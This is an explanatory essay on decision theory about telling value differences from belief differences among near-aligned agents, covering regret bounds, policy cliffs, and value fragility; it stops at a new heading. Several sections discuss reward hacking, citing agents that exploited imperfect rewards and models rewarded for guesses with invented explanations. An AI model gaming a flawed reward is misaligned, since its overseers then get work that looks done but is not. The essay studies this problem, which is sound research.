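# Small Differences in Values Between Aligned Agents, and How to Tell Them from Differences in Belief

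## Utilities, beliefs and what it means for two agents to be aligned

In decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, an agent is anything that chooses between options, usually a person but sometimes a company or a computer program. Its choices depend on what it wants and what it believes. Two agents who want nearly the same things can still choose differently, and an observer cannot immediately tell whether their aims differ or only their beliefs.

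Two hospital doctors, Ruth and Omar, are treating the same patient for pneumonia, and both want the patient to live. The patient's record lists a penicillin allergy. Ruth would give penicillin anyway, and Omar would give a second-choice antibiotic. A simple explanation is that they disagree about whether the allergy is real, though one might instead suspect Omar of caring more about blame than about the patient, or Ruth of being reckless.

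Doctors have good reason to disagree about that. According to Harris, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Direct oral amoxicillin challenge in a tertiary care center*, ten percent of hospital patients have a recorded penicillin allergy, and over 90 percent of those records are wrong. They reviewed 94 patients at Duke University Hospital who took a test dose of amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, and 93 tested negative. But the hospital's protocol was for patients whose allergy already looked low-risk, so Omar's caution is reasonable if this patient's history looks worse. His caution also carries risks. Shankaran, Adochio and colleagues (2025), in *An inpatient antimicrobial stewardship team driven penicillin allergy delabeling protocol*, link the allergy label with more drug resistance, longer hospital stays and more deaths, so both doctors are trying to protect the same patient from a real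 danger.

### How credences and utilities combine

The standard model of such a choice needs a list of possible actions and a list of possible outcomes. It also needs a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, and a set of credences, the probabilities the agent assigns to each outcome if it takes each action. The expected utility of an action A is then

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

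where U(o) is the utility of outcome o and P_A(o) is the agent's credence that o will follow if it does A. In words, multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. The agent prefers the action with the highest total. (Philosophers dispute how to read the "if" in unusual cases, where the act itself is evidence about how the world already stands. In ordinary cases the rival readings agree.)

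*Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, describes a case in which your sister has pneumonia and you assign utility 1 to her survival and 0 to her death. You think she has a 0.9 chance of surviving if she gets penicillin and a 0.3 chance if she doesn't. The expected utilities are therefore 0.9 and 0.3, so you give her the penicillin.

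The numbers below are invented and much more alarming than real allergy figures. Suppose Ruth and Omar both think that penicillin has a 0.9 chance of saving a patient without the allergy, and that a patient with the allergy who takes it has a 0.2 chance of recovering and a 0.8 chance of dying from the drug. The second-choice antibiotic has a 0.75 chance of saving a patient, whether or not the patient has the allergy. Recovery has utility 1 and death from the infection has utility 0. Their colleague Lena agrees with Ruth about every probability but thinks killing a patient with a prescription is far worse than losing one to the disease.

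| Doctor | Credence that the allergy is real | Utility of death from the drug | Expected utility of penicillin | Expected utility of the other drug | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.1 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.75 | Penicillin |
| Omar | 0.5 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.75 | Other drug |
| Lena | 0.1 | −1.5 | 0.71 | 0.75 | Other drug |

Omar differs from Ruth only in a credence, and Lena differs from Ruth only in a utility. Omar and Lena write the same prescription, so we can't tell from the prescription alone whether the credence or the utility led to it. The formula multiplies credences by utilities, so neither determines a choice on its own.

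### Ends and means

All three doctors want the patient to live, and penicillin matters to them only so far as it helps achieve that. A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental value is something it wants for what it leads to. Yudkowsky points out that the two are easy to confuse in English because "I want to save my sister" and "I want to give my sister penicillin" use the same verb.

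In the formula, terminal values are in the utility function, which applies to outcomes, while instrumental values come from the credences. If you became convinced that penicillin causes pneumonia, you would no longer want to give it to your sister, but you would want to save her just as much. An instrumental value is a planning shortcut, and once the means stops leading to the end, there is no reason left to want it. Someone who wants chocolate from a shop wants to drive there, and so wants to get into the car, but would not rip the door off to get in.

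An agent can have a terminal value and still decline to pursue it when the other consequences are bad enough. Suppose that saving your sister would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. You would not save her, but you would still value her life for its own sake. In this model, an outcome includes everything that follows from an action, so "sister lives, Earth destroyed" is a single outcome with a very low utility.

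The kind of value behind a choice can matter a great deal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an AI assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. Alice may like vegetables, or she may dislike them but believe they are healthy. In the first case a good assistant cooks more vegetables, and in the second it looks for a healthier ice cream.

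They also built a small mathematical example in which confusing the two is disastrous. An agent moves between three states. It spends most of its time in a common state that gives no reward. From there it can occasionally reach a stepping stone, where it loses one unit per period, and then move on to a goal that gives a large reward before it returns to the common state. The best policy is to pass through the stepping stone as fast as possible. But suppose the designer rewards the stepping stone for being useful, at a twentieth of the reward for the goal. If the waits in the common state are long enough, the agent maximizes its own score by staying on the stepping stone forever. By the true score it then loses one unit every period, which is the worst possible result. The example is deliberately extreme, since it depends on a goal that the agent can rarely revisit and a stepping stone where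 it can stay as long as it likes. But it refutes the idea that an agent rewarded for sensible means will always behave roughly sensibly.

### Disputes that only look like disputes over values

People argue mostly about instrumental values, such as laws, treatments and diets. Two people who want opposite laws can seem to want opposite outcomes. But two people who both want less crime can disagree about banning guns because one believes a ban would reduce crime and the other believes it would increase it. Yudkowsky complains that each side in such a dispute tends to conclude that the other must be made up of sociopaths. A supporter of gun rights may also value freedom, perhaps for its own sake, so the dispute may not be only about what a ban would cause. Some moral disputes do seem to be about terminal values. Yudkowsky does not think, for example, that an argument over female circumcision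 is really about the best way to achieve a shared aim.

The same dispute can have different sources. *Four Types of Disagreement*, a forum essay, describes an argument between Alice, a vegetarian, and Bob, who eats meat. Bob may doubt that animals are sentient, which is a difference in belief. He may accept that they are sentient but hold that human convenience outweighs their suffering, which is a difference in values. Or he may share Alice's view on both points but think that one shopper's choices barely affect factory farming. The essay calls this third kind of disagreement strategic, but it is also a difference in belief, because it concerns the effects of an action. Finally, Alice and Bob may agree on all of this and disagree only about what the word "vegan" means.

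The economist Milton Friedman thought that most public disputes about economics come down to differences in belief. His main example in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (Friedman 1966, first published in 1953) was the minimum wage. Supporters and opponents both want workers to earn a living wage, but supporters predict that a legal minimum will reduce poverty, while opponents predict that it will put people out of work and increase poverty. Friedman thought better economics could in principle settle that disagreement, whereas differences in basic values were ones "about which men can ultimately only fight".

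Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1997) tested this judgment in *Why Do Economists Disagree About Policy?* by surveying specialists at 40 leading American research universities. Sixty-five labour economists (39 percent of those asked) and 69 public-finance economists (66 percent) gave their views on policies, their best estimates of the relevant economic quantities, and their values. Their policy views correlated more closely with their values than with their estimates. Even on the minimum wage, a labour economist's estimate of teenage job losses poorly predicted whether that economist wanted to raise it.

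That is a problem for Friedman's view, though it does not show that economists differ in their terminal values. The "values" questions covered income redistribution, efficiency versus equity, and individual versus social responsibility. Fuchs and colleagues concede that one could also call the answers general policy preferences. Someone may favour redistribution because they believe that a pound does more good in a poor household than in a rich one, in which case their preference is an instrumental value that depends on a belief.

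More data has not ended the argument either. *Was Friedman Wrong about Minimum Wage*, an article from the libertarian Cato Institute, reports one estimate that when California raised the minimum wage for large fast-food chains to $20 an hour, employment in the sector fell by 2.7 percent relative to the rest of the country, or about 18,000 jobs. Supporters of such rises tend to quote the percentage, and opponents the number of jobs. Perhaps they weigh a lost job differently. But part of the dispute may still be about the facts, because some opponents also suspect that employers quietly cut benefits, which job counts would miss.

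### Putting two utility functions on one scale

Lena's values differ from Ruth's. To tell whether they differ a little or a lot, we have to compare their utility functions, and comparing the raw numbers doesn't help.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains why with three holidays. You prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To measure the gaps between them, you compare Bangkok for certain with a lottery for either Cardiff or Amsterdam. If you are indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is three in four, Bangkok lies three-quarters of the way from Amsterdam up to Cardiff. Utilities of 0 for Amsterdam, 0.75 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff represent this, and so do 1, 4 and 5, which come from multiplying the first set by four and adding one. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding a constant does the same to every expected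 utility, so the order of the options never changes. Your preferences determine the utility function except for the choice of scale and zero point, provided they meet certain consistency conditions, which real people sometimes violate.

Subtracting one person's utilities from another's is therefore meaningless as it stands. The two functions above differ by four units on Cardiff, yet they describe the same traveller. The opposite mistake, treating only the order of the outcomes as meaningful, is just as easy to make. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker faces a 60 percent chance of rain and must decide whether to take an umbrella. Getting wet has utility 0, staying dry with an umbrella to carry has 5, and staying dry without one has 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 4. If the three utilities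 are changed to 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4.

Rescaling both utility functions so that getting wet is 0 and walking dry and unburdened is 1 shows that the two walkers differ only in the value they give to carrying the umbrella. It is worth 0.5 to the first walker and 0.33 to the second. Leaving it at home is worth 0.4 to both, which falls between those two values, so they choose differently.

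Pinning the best and worst outcomes is only one way to rescale. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* also describes pinning the best outcome and the average, and *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues for giving every function the same variance (spread around its average). The choice affects how big a value difference looks, and a difference can only be small relative to some range of outcomes. Suppose we add death by lightning to the walkers' outcomes, and both rate it 99 times as far below getting wet as getting wet is below a dry, unburdened walk. With lightning pinned at 0, carrying the umbrella is worth 0.995 to one walker and 0.993 to the other. The gap has shrunk a hundredfold, but they still disagree about the umbrella.

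Rescaling also doesn't show how strongly anyone feels. You and I might give identical answers to every question about the three holidays, even though I would love to go to Cardiff and you merely dislike it least. This difference matters for deciding which of us gets the ticket, but not for predicting what each of us will choose, because the overall intensity of a person's feelings doesn't affect how their own options compare.

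Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act so as to collect reward, have a more practical test of closeness. They measure how much one could lose by pursuing the wrong reward function. This loss, called regret, is how much worse the chosen option is than the best available one, judged by a stated utility function. *STARC* (2023) defines a family of distances between reward functions, computed by first removing differences that cannot affect the ranking of policies (rules for choosing actions) and then removing differences of scale. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that such a distance puts both an upper and a lower limit on worst-case regret, so a small distance does guarantee a limited loss. But the distance depends on the probabilities with which actions lead to new situations, so two reward functions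 that count as identical in one environment can count as different in another.

### Value gaps, belief gaps and near-aligned agents

A value gap is a difference in terminal values between two agents, like the one between Lena and Ruth. A belief gap is a difference in their credences, including their beliefs about what causes what, like the one between Omar and Ruth. Real people usually differ in both ways. Philosophers who think moral claims are true or false regardless of what anyone feels may regard a value gap as a disagreement about facts, but they can still ask whether two people would continue to disagree if they agreed on the empirical facts about drugs, wages or crime.

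Two agents are near-aligned when their terminal values rank the outcomes they usually meet in almost the same way. The ranking has to include gambles as well as certainties, because the two walkers ranked wet, burdened and free in the same order and still disagreed. Since the definition covers only the outcomes they usually meet, near-aligned agents may hold opposite views of some strange outcome that neither has had to consider. They can also disagree constantly about what to do, because the definition leaves out beliefs.

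Three questions remain open. Can a difference in values too small to notice in daily life reverse a choice, and if so, how much is lost? When two agents choose differently, how can we tell whether their values or their beliefs are responsible? Do people have utility functions definite enough to compare?

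## How a small difference in values can reverse a choice, and what the reversal costs

The two walkers disagreed about the umbrella because one minded carrying it slightly more than the other did. Their example doesn't show whether the disagreement led to a large loss, which is easier to measure with a budget.

Nadia and Tom are advising a town on how to divide £100,000 between a library and a swimming pool. They both like both projects, but Nadia gives each thousand pounds for the library a weight of 0.51 and each thousand for the pool a weight of 0.49, while Tom has the same weights the other way round. Suppose value is linear, meaning that the last pound spent on either project does as much good as the first. If x thousand pounds go to the library and y thousand to the pool, Nadia's utility is 0.51x + 0.49y.

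Each pound that Nadia moves from the pool to the library raises her utility slightly, so she gives the library the whole budget (100/0), while Tom gives it all to the pool (0/100). If the town follows Tom, Nadia gets a utility of 49 instead of 51, a loss of about 4 percent, and Tom loses just as much if the town follows her. The losses are small, even though an onlooker who saw only the two budgets might think Nadia and Tom had nothing in common.

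If Nadia's weight on the library falls gradually from 0.51 to 0.49 while her weight on the pool rises to match, the best utility she can get falls gradually from 51 to 50 and then rises back to 51, because it is 100 times the larger weight. But her choice stays at 100/0 until the weights are equal, when every split is equally good, and then jumps to 0/100.

The 4 percent figure depends on the arbitrary choice to give zero utility to a town with neither building, so money is a safer measure. Nadia would get a utility of 49 from about £96,100 if she could spend it her own way, so following Tom costs her the equivalent of £3,900.

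The result is different if each extra pound does less good than the one before. Let Nadia's utility be 0.51 ln x + 0.49 ln y. She now splits the budget 51/49, because the last pound then does equal good in both places (0.51/x = 0.49/y). Tom splits it 49/51. Choosing Tom's split instead of Nadia's lowers her utility by 0.02 × ln(51/49), or about 0.0008, the same loss as if the town cut the whole budget by £80.

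| | Linear value | Logarithmic value |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia's split | 100/0 | 51/49 |
| Tom's split | 0/100 | 49/51 |
| What Tom's split costs Nadia | £3,900 | £80 |

With logarithmic value, Nadia's utility is almost flat around her best split, so a small shift loses her very little. If the weights are 0.5 + d and 0.5 − d, her loss is 200d in the linear case and roughly 8d² in the logarithmic case. Halving the gap between her and Tom halves the linear loss but quarters the logarithmic one.

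Diminishing returns are common, and they turn many disagreements about what to fund into disagreements about how much. But they only help if the parties can compromise. If the town has only one building site, Nadia and Tom again face an all-or-nothing choice.

### The most a reversal can cost

Suppose for now that two agents agree about all the probabilities, and that their utility functions u and v are on the same scale and differ by at most ε on every outcome. Let U(A) and V(A) be the expected utilities of an option A under u and v. Let a be the best option according to u, and b the best according to v. How much can the first agent lose by taking b?

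1. For every option A, U(A) and V(A) differ by at most ε, because they are averages, with the same weights, of numbers that differ by at most ε.
2. So U(a) ≤ V(a) + ε.
3. Since b is the best option according to v, V(a) ≤ V(b).
4. By step 1 again, V(b) ≤ U(b) + ε.

Chaining these together gives

$$U(a) \le V(a)+\varepsilon \le V(b)+\varepsilon \le U(b)+2\varepsilon$$

so the regret, U(a) − U(b), is at most 2ε.

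With linear value, Nadia's and Tom's utilities for a split differ by 0.02 times the difference between x and y. This is largest at the two ends, where it comes to 2, so the bound is 4. Nadia actually loses only 2, which makes the bound look loose. But we can also add the two agents' losses together:

$$[U(a)-U(b)]+[V(b)-V(a)] = [U(a)-V(a)]-[U(b)-V(b)] \le 2\varepsilon$$

Nadia's loss of 2 and Tom's loss of 2 add up to the full 4. One agent can lose the full 2ε only if the other loses nothing. Suppose Priya weights the library and the pool equally, so she doesn't care which one the town picks. Her values are within 1 of Nadia's on every split. If she arbitrarily gives everything to the pool, she loses nothing and Nadia loses 2, twice the gap between them.

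So a small difference in values can reverse only close choices. If Nadia's favourite option beats every alternative by more than 2ε, then anyone within ε of her on every outcome must choose it too, because following their choice can leave her at most 2ε worse off.

But whether 2ε is small depends on what else could have happened. When the town spends the full £100,000, Nadia's utility is 50 + 0.01(x − y) and Tom's is 50 − 0.01(x − y), so they rank the splits in opposite orders. Across these splits her utility only varies between 49 and 51, and Tom's choice gives her the lowest. *STARC* gives the general case. If a reward function isn't constant, multiplying it by a tiny positive number and by the negative of that number gives two reward functions that can be as close numerically as you like, but that rank all policies in opposite orders.

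*STARC* therefore divides regret by the difference in value between the best and worst policies. Nadia's regret from Tom's split is then 100 percent. If the town could also waste the money, her utilities would range from 0 to 51, and her regret from the same split would be 4 percent. Both figures are right, because Nadia and Tom disagree completely about how to divide the money but agree almost completely that the town should spend it on a library or a pool rather than waste it.

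### When the choice repeats

Suppose the town sets a budget every year, and that a year's utility counts for γ times as much as the same utility one year earlier, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If two agents' rewards differ by at most ε each year, the values they give to any fixed policy differ by at most

$$\varepsilon+\gamma\varepsilon+\gamma^2\varepsilon+\dots=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

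The four steps above then apply to policies as well as single options, and an agent that follows the other agent's best policy loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives the equivalent argument for an agent that plans with an imperfect model of its surroundings. The agent loses at most twice the error in the model's value for a fixed policy.

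The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is an effective horizon, roughly the number of periods that matter. With γ = 0.5 the bound is 4ε, with γ = 0.9 it is 20ε, and with γ = 0.99 it is 200ε. The total value at stake grows at the same rate. With γ = 0.9, Nadia's yearly loss of 2 adds up to 20, out of a total of 510 if her preferred option were always chosen, so she still loses about 4 percent.

### The same jump from a difference in belief

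Nadia and Tom could write the same two budgets even if they had the same values. Suppose both care only about keeping teenagers out of trouble. Nadia thinks each thousand pounds keeps 0.51 teenagers out of trouble if it goes to the library and 0.49 if it goes to the pool, and Tom thinks the reverse. The arithmetic is the same as before, so they again choose 100/0 and 0/100, and nobody could tell from the budgets whether they differed in values or in beliefs. But who made the mistake now depends on the facts. If Nadia is right, Tom's plan leaves two more teenagers in trouble than hers, and Tom would regret that too.

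The proof also covers differences in belief, with one change. Suppose two agents share utilities that run from 0 to 1, and for each option, moving at most δ of the probability between outcomes turns one agent's credences into the other's. Their expected utilities for each option then differ by at most δ, and an agent who follows the other's choice loses at most 2δ by its own credences. Ruth and Omar, the doctors who disagreed about whether an allergy was real, put the chance that penicillin would save the patient at 0.83 and 0.55, and both gave the second drug 0.75. Ruth would therefore expect to lose 0.08 by following Omar's choice, and Omar would expect to lose 0.20 by following hers. The two losses add up to 0.28, the difference between their estimates for penicillin.

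Over many periods, small differences in belief can do far more damage than small differences in values. Lobel and Parr analyse an agent that earns a reward between 0 and 1 each period and has slightly wrong rewards, beliefs about what leads to what, or both. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, it can earn a discounted total of at most 100. If its rewards are off by 0.01 each period, it misjudges the value of a policy by at most 1. If it instead misplaces 1 percent of the probability each period, their formula allows an error of almost 50.

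In Lobel and Parr's example, you are in a state that gives a reward of 1 every period forever, but you wrongly believe that each period there is a 1 percent chance of moving permanently to a state that gives no reward. You therefore put the chance of still receiving the reward after 100 periods at only 37 percent. Errors about rewards add up, whereas an error about transitions changes where you expect to be when later errors occur. An older and widely used version of the formula would allow an error of 99 here, because it counts the same misplaced probability more than once. Lobel and Parr's version gives the tightest possible limit, since the error in their example reaches it exactly.

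### Ties and the policy cliff

In the linear budget, the choice jumped at the point where all the splits were tied. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves general results of this kind for reinforcement learning, with the training of large language models in mind.

When a reward function changes, the value of each action (assuming the agent acts as well as possible afterwards) changes by at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest change in reward, so values change continuously. The policy also changes continuously if every situation has exactly one best action under the original reward function and all nearby ones. For example, Nadia's logarithmic budget moves gradually from 51/49 towards 49/51 as her weights change. If an agent instead has a finite list of actions, its policy can't change gradually, so a small enough change in reward leaves it unchanged.

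A tie removes this protection. Xu shows that if two actions tie for best in some situation, an arbitrarily small change in reward can make either one strictly better. The proof raises the value of one tied action by a tiny amount η, then solves for the rewards that would produce the new values. These differ from the old rewards by at most (1 + γ)η. Even if the agent chooses at random among m tied actions, the chance of taking the favoured one still jumps from 1/m to certainty. A tiny change can only narrow the set of best actions, not add one that was clearly worse, which fits the earlier finding that small differences in values reverse only close calls.

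How often ties occur may depend on the task. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*, Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024) say that the best policy usually changes smoothly with the reward function and jumps only at scattered points, and that they don't see these exceptions in practice. Their experiments included a simulated running robot and the game Ms. Pac-Man, where an exact tie would be unlikely. Xu argues that ties are normal in language, because many sentences continue a text equally well. Training can also create ties. If a model is rewarded only for a correct final answer, then a short solution, a long one and a lucky guess with an invented explanation all earn the same reward.

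A small extra reward can then decide between them. Xu cites work by Aggarwal and Welleck, who gave a model 1 point for a correct answer and subtracted 0.0003 points for each token (a word or piece of a word) by which its reasoning missed a requested length. The model learned to keep to the length and got more answers right than a version with a hard limit. The small penalty can add up, though, since a solution that misses the length by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3 points, almost a third of the reward for a correct answer.

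Xu also ran experiments on a model that handles text and images. It was built from Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct and trained with separate reward models for safety, human values and general requests. Two versions were trained on the same data and differed only in a slight change to the safety reward model. Their scores diverged widely on safety and human-values tests that were unlike the training data. A third version kept the original reward models but was trained without about 200 prompts that human annotators had struggled to classify as unsafe or normal. Its scores also changed a lot.

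These results fit the theory, but they are weak evidence for it. Xu doesn't quantify the change in safety rewards. Each condition had only one model, so ordinary variation between training runs could also explain part of the difference. A large change in test scores also doesn't show that the model was near a tie. Xu acknowledges that the theory hasn't yet been tested systematically.

### Smoothing the jump with randomness

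An agent can avoid the cliff by choosing partly at random, favouring better options without committing to the best one. The usual rule is called softmax. With two options whose utilities are U₁ and U₂, the agent picks the first with probability

$$p_1=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(U_1-U_2)/\alpha}}$$

where α, the temperature, sets how random the choice is. At a very low temperature the agent nearly always takes the better option, and at a very high one it nearly tosses a coin.

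Suppose the town must give everything to either the library or the pool. Nadia values these at 51 and 49, and Tom at 49 and 51.

| Temperature | Chance that Nadia picks the library | Chance that Tom picks the library | Nadia's average loss from her own randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 2% | 0.04 |
| 10 | 55% | 45% | 0.90 |

At a temperature of 10, their small difference in values produces only a small difference in behaviour. Xu proves that, for a single decision, the probabilities that two softmax agents give to any option differ by at most the largest difference between their rewards divided by twice the temperature. Here that is 2/20, or 10 percentage points, which is almost exactly the gap in the table. At a temperature of 0.5 the formula gives 200 percentage points, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 100. For repeated decisions Xu's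 limit is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), so an agent with a long horizon needs a higher temperature for the same guarantee.

The drawback is that Nadia now often acts against her own preferences. At temperature 10, she loses 0.90 on average even when she decides for herself. She loses 1.10 on average when she follows a softmax Tom, compared with the 2 she would lose by following a Tom who always picks the pool. Worse, softmax gives every option some chance. If burning the money were a third option, with utility 0, Nadia would choose it about once in 300 decisions at this temperature.

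### Why some comparison always comes out reversed

Nadia and Tom disagree about the best option, but two agents can also agree about the best and worst options and disagree about how good an option in between is. The traveller in the earlier example puts Bangkok at 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. A companion ranks the cities in the same order but puts Bangkok at 0.70. If each is offered either Bangkok or a lottery with a 72.5 percent chance of Cardiff and a 27.5 percent chance of Amsterdam, the traveller takes Bangkok and the companion takes the lottery.

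In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite order. An agent that improves its score on one function might do worse on the other. They prove that if an agent can freely adjust the probabilities of its actions, even within a narrow range, two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all the available policies identically or one of them is indifferent between all of those policies. This remains true if the agent is restricted to nearly optimal policies or to nearly deterministic ones.

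For policies that can change over time, the proof generalizes the holiday example. If two reward functions are not hackable, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Mixing these two policies in different proportions gives a scale, and each other policy's point on it under a given function is the mixture with the same value. If a policy had different points under the two functions, a mixture halfway between them would be better than the policy under one function and worse under the other. That would make the functions hackable, so every policy must have the same point under both.

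A reward can stop being hackable when the agent has only a fixed list of policies to choose from. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, the robot never prefers one set of rooms to another when the owner prefers the other. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms, while the owner would rather have those two cleaned.

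Even the safe version fails if the robot can randomize. Cleaning only the attic, with probability 0.6, then scores higher than cleaning the kitchen for certain and the attic with probability 0.5, although the owner gets 0.6 on average from the first plan and 1.5 from the second.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of policies, every reward function has a different partner that is not hackable with respect to it and not indifferent between all the policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a gap in this result, which fails when the frequencies with which the policies take each action in each state all lie on a single line.

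The main theorem shows that a reversal exists, but not that anyone will encounter it or lose much by it. The two travellers would each lose only 0.025 by taking the other's choice. The same proof as before shows that if two reward functions are within ε of each other at every step, an agent with either one loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) by making the choice that is best under the other.

Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict and suggest ignoring reversals below some threshold. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who wrote imperfect reward functions for nine settings and found that agents exploited them in five. The problem therefore occurs in practice, but the theorem can't be used to predict in which settings.

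*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a matching result for beliefs. If two agents have the same rewards but different models of what leads to what, and can freely adjust the probabilities of their actions, they will rank some two policies in opposite orders, unless their models produce identical rankings or one model makes all policies equally good. With beliefs, limiting the agents to a finite list of policies doesn't always make it possible to avoid such a reversal.

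The paper also shows that a value gap could have produced any single reversal that a belief gap produces, so one reversed comparison can't prove that beliefs were responsible. If you rank policy A above policy B, and someone with different beliefs ranks B above A, a new reward function can make you prefer B without changing your beliefs. It rewards each action in each state according to how much more often B takes it than A does. This function may look nothing like your old one, so the result doesn't show that a small belief gap is equivalent to a small value gap.

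The converse is false. If one agent wants only to press the red button and another wants only to press the blue one, no belief about what happens afterwards will make either of them switch.

The paper also calculates how far ahead two agents can plan before their beliefs cause a serious disagreement. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the two models misplace at most 1 percent of the probability at each step. For effective horizons of up to 11 periods, the agents never rank two policies in opposite orders by more than 1 point each. Making the beliefs a hundred times more accurate extends this horizon only to 101 periods.

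### Why closeness has to hold on every outcome

The 2ε bound assumes that the two agents nearly agree about every outcome. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) notes that some research on robust planning likewise assumes that an imperfect reward never differs from the true one by more than a fixed amount. This assumption is demanding, and near-agreement on average is not enough to guarantee the bound.

Suppose the town receives 1,000 proposals. Nadia and Tom give identical ratings, between 0 and 1, to 999 of them. The last is a plan to drain the reservoir to fill the pool, which Nadia rates −10 and Tom rates 2. Their ratings differ by only 0.012 on average. But Tom chooses the reservoir plan, and if Nadia's favourite proposal is worth 1 point to her, she loses 11 points. Comparing their views on 20 proposals picked at random would miss the problem 98 percent of the time.

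*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduces a distance called EPIC that averages over a chosen sample of situations. The paper proves that a small distance limits regret, but because EPIC averages, the limit includes a multiplier K, which measures how much more often either agent's best policy brings about some event than the sample does. Each proposal makes up a thousandth of a random sample, but Tom picks the reservoir plan every time, so K is 1,000. Multiplying the average difference of 0.012 by 1,000 gives 12, the full size of the disagreement about the reservoir. In an environment with 100 states and 10 actions, K can reach 100,000 even if the sample covers everything equally.

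Watching what an agent does can be just as misleading. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a machine that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. As long as A is available, the machine does exactly what the user wants. If A becomes unavailable, the machine chooses C, the user's last choice.

*STARC* avoids relying on a sample by using the range of results that policies can achieve. In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random simulated environments, one of its distances had a correlation of 0.87 with regret, compared with 0.78 for the original EPIC. This is a clear improvement, but the environments had only 32 states and their possible outcomes were known.

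Whether a difference in values is harmless depends on both the distance between the values and how they turn into outcomes. The reservoir is probably safe if Tom only writes the first draft of the budget and Nadia can revise it every year, but not if he can sign the contract this afternoon. So one way to study the danger is to vary first the values and then the decision process, holding the other fixed each time.

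Alternatively, we can leave the process out and ask which measure of distance between two agents' values guarantees that, among the achievable outcomes, the best one for one agent is nearly the best for the other. An answer would apply to committees, companies and machines. But the process partly determines which outcomes are achievable, so we eventually have to consider it.

Nadia's logarithmic budget shows what such a measure might look like. Near her best split, her loss is about 0.0002 times the square of the amount moved, measured in thousands of pounds. A realistic plan can also change in many other ways, such as the opening hours or the colour of the doors, and each would have its own coefficient. Nadia loses little from even a large disagreement with Tom if they can change the plan only in ways she barely cares about, but she can lose a lot from a small one if they can change things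 she cares about a great deal.

These numbers are reliable only close to Nadia's favourite plan. For a 99/1 split, the formula predicts a loss of 0.46, but the true loss is 1.57, which for her is as bad as losing about four-fifths of the budget.

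## Why strong optimisation can make small differences matter more

Tom found the plan to drain the reservoir because he considered all 1,000 proposals. If he had read only ten, picked at random, there is a 99 percent chance he would have missed it and chosen the same project as Nadia. Their values differ by the same amount either way, but a longer search is more likely to find an option they strongly disagree about.

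Strong optimisation means searching a very large set of options for the one that scores highest on a utility function. Value fragility is the claim that a future strongly optimised for one set of values is worth little when judged by a slightly different set. If the claim is true, two near-aligned agents may get on well while neither can change the world very much, but once one of them can, it may bring about a future that is worth little by the other's values.

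### The argument for fragile value

The claim comes from Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009), which argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goal system shaping it has inherited human values in detail. A mind with nearly all our values but no dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another might want our favourite feelings without caring whether they correspond to anything, so that it feels as if it has made discoveries and helped friends without doing either. Yudkowsky also imagines a mind that makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys them, though he is unsure whether such a mind is possible. He claims that there is more than one value whose absence would be fatal, not that this is true of every value.

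Even a very intelligent mind has no reason to consider repetition a mistake if it doesn't object to it. It would try new things only while that helped it find something better, and then stick with the best thing it had found. In Yudkowsky's view, our wish for novelty for its own sake is an accident of evolution that other successful minds needn't share.

These are examples, and they don't tell us why small differences in general should lead to disaster. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), looks for a general argument. The closest he finds runs roughly as follows:

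1. An agent searches an enormous set of options for the one that scores highest on its utility function.
2. Its utility function differs slightly from yours, though the two agree about most familiar options.
3. Across the enormous set, this agreement breaks down, so a top score on the agent's function tells you nothing about the score on yours.
4. You should therefore expect the winning option to be worth about as much to you as one picked at random.
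5. A random arrangement of matter and energy is worth almost nothing to you.

Step 3 is called extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

Carlsmith points out that the argument applies just as well to two people as to machines. Some of his friends would be happy with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or of wonderful experiences inside a simulation, both of which Yudkowsky thinks worthless. Two people who both want to maximize pleasure might have slightly different ideas of the best pleasure, and each might fill the universe with something the other finds pointless. Anyone who took this argument seriously enough would trust nobody else with unlimited power, and wouldn't even trust themselves next year, because a good book might have changed their values a little by then.

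Carlsmith doesn't hold this view. He thinks the argument is far from conclusive, because it doesn't explain when or why the agreement in step 3 breaks down. The argument might also fail when applied to people if careful reflection would make their values converge, but he regards that as a convenient hypothesis that still needs a defence.

### Which small differences count

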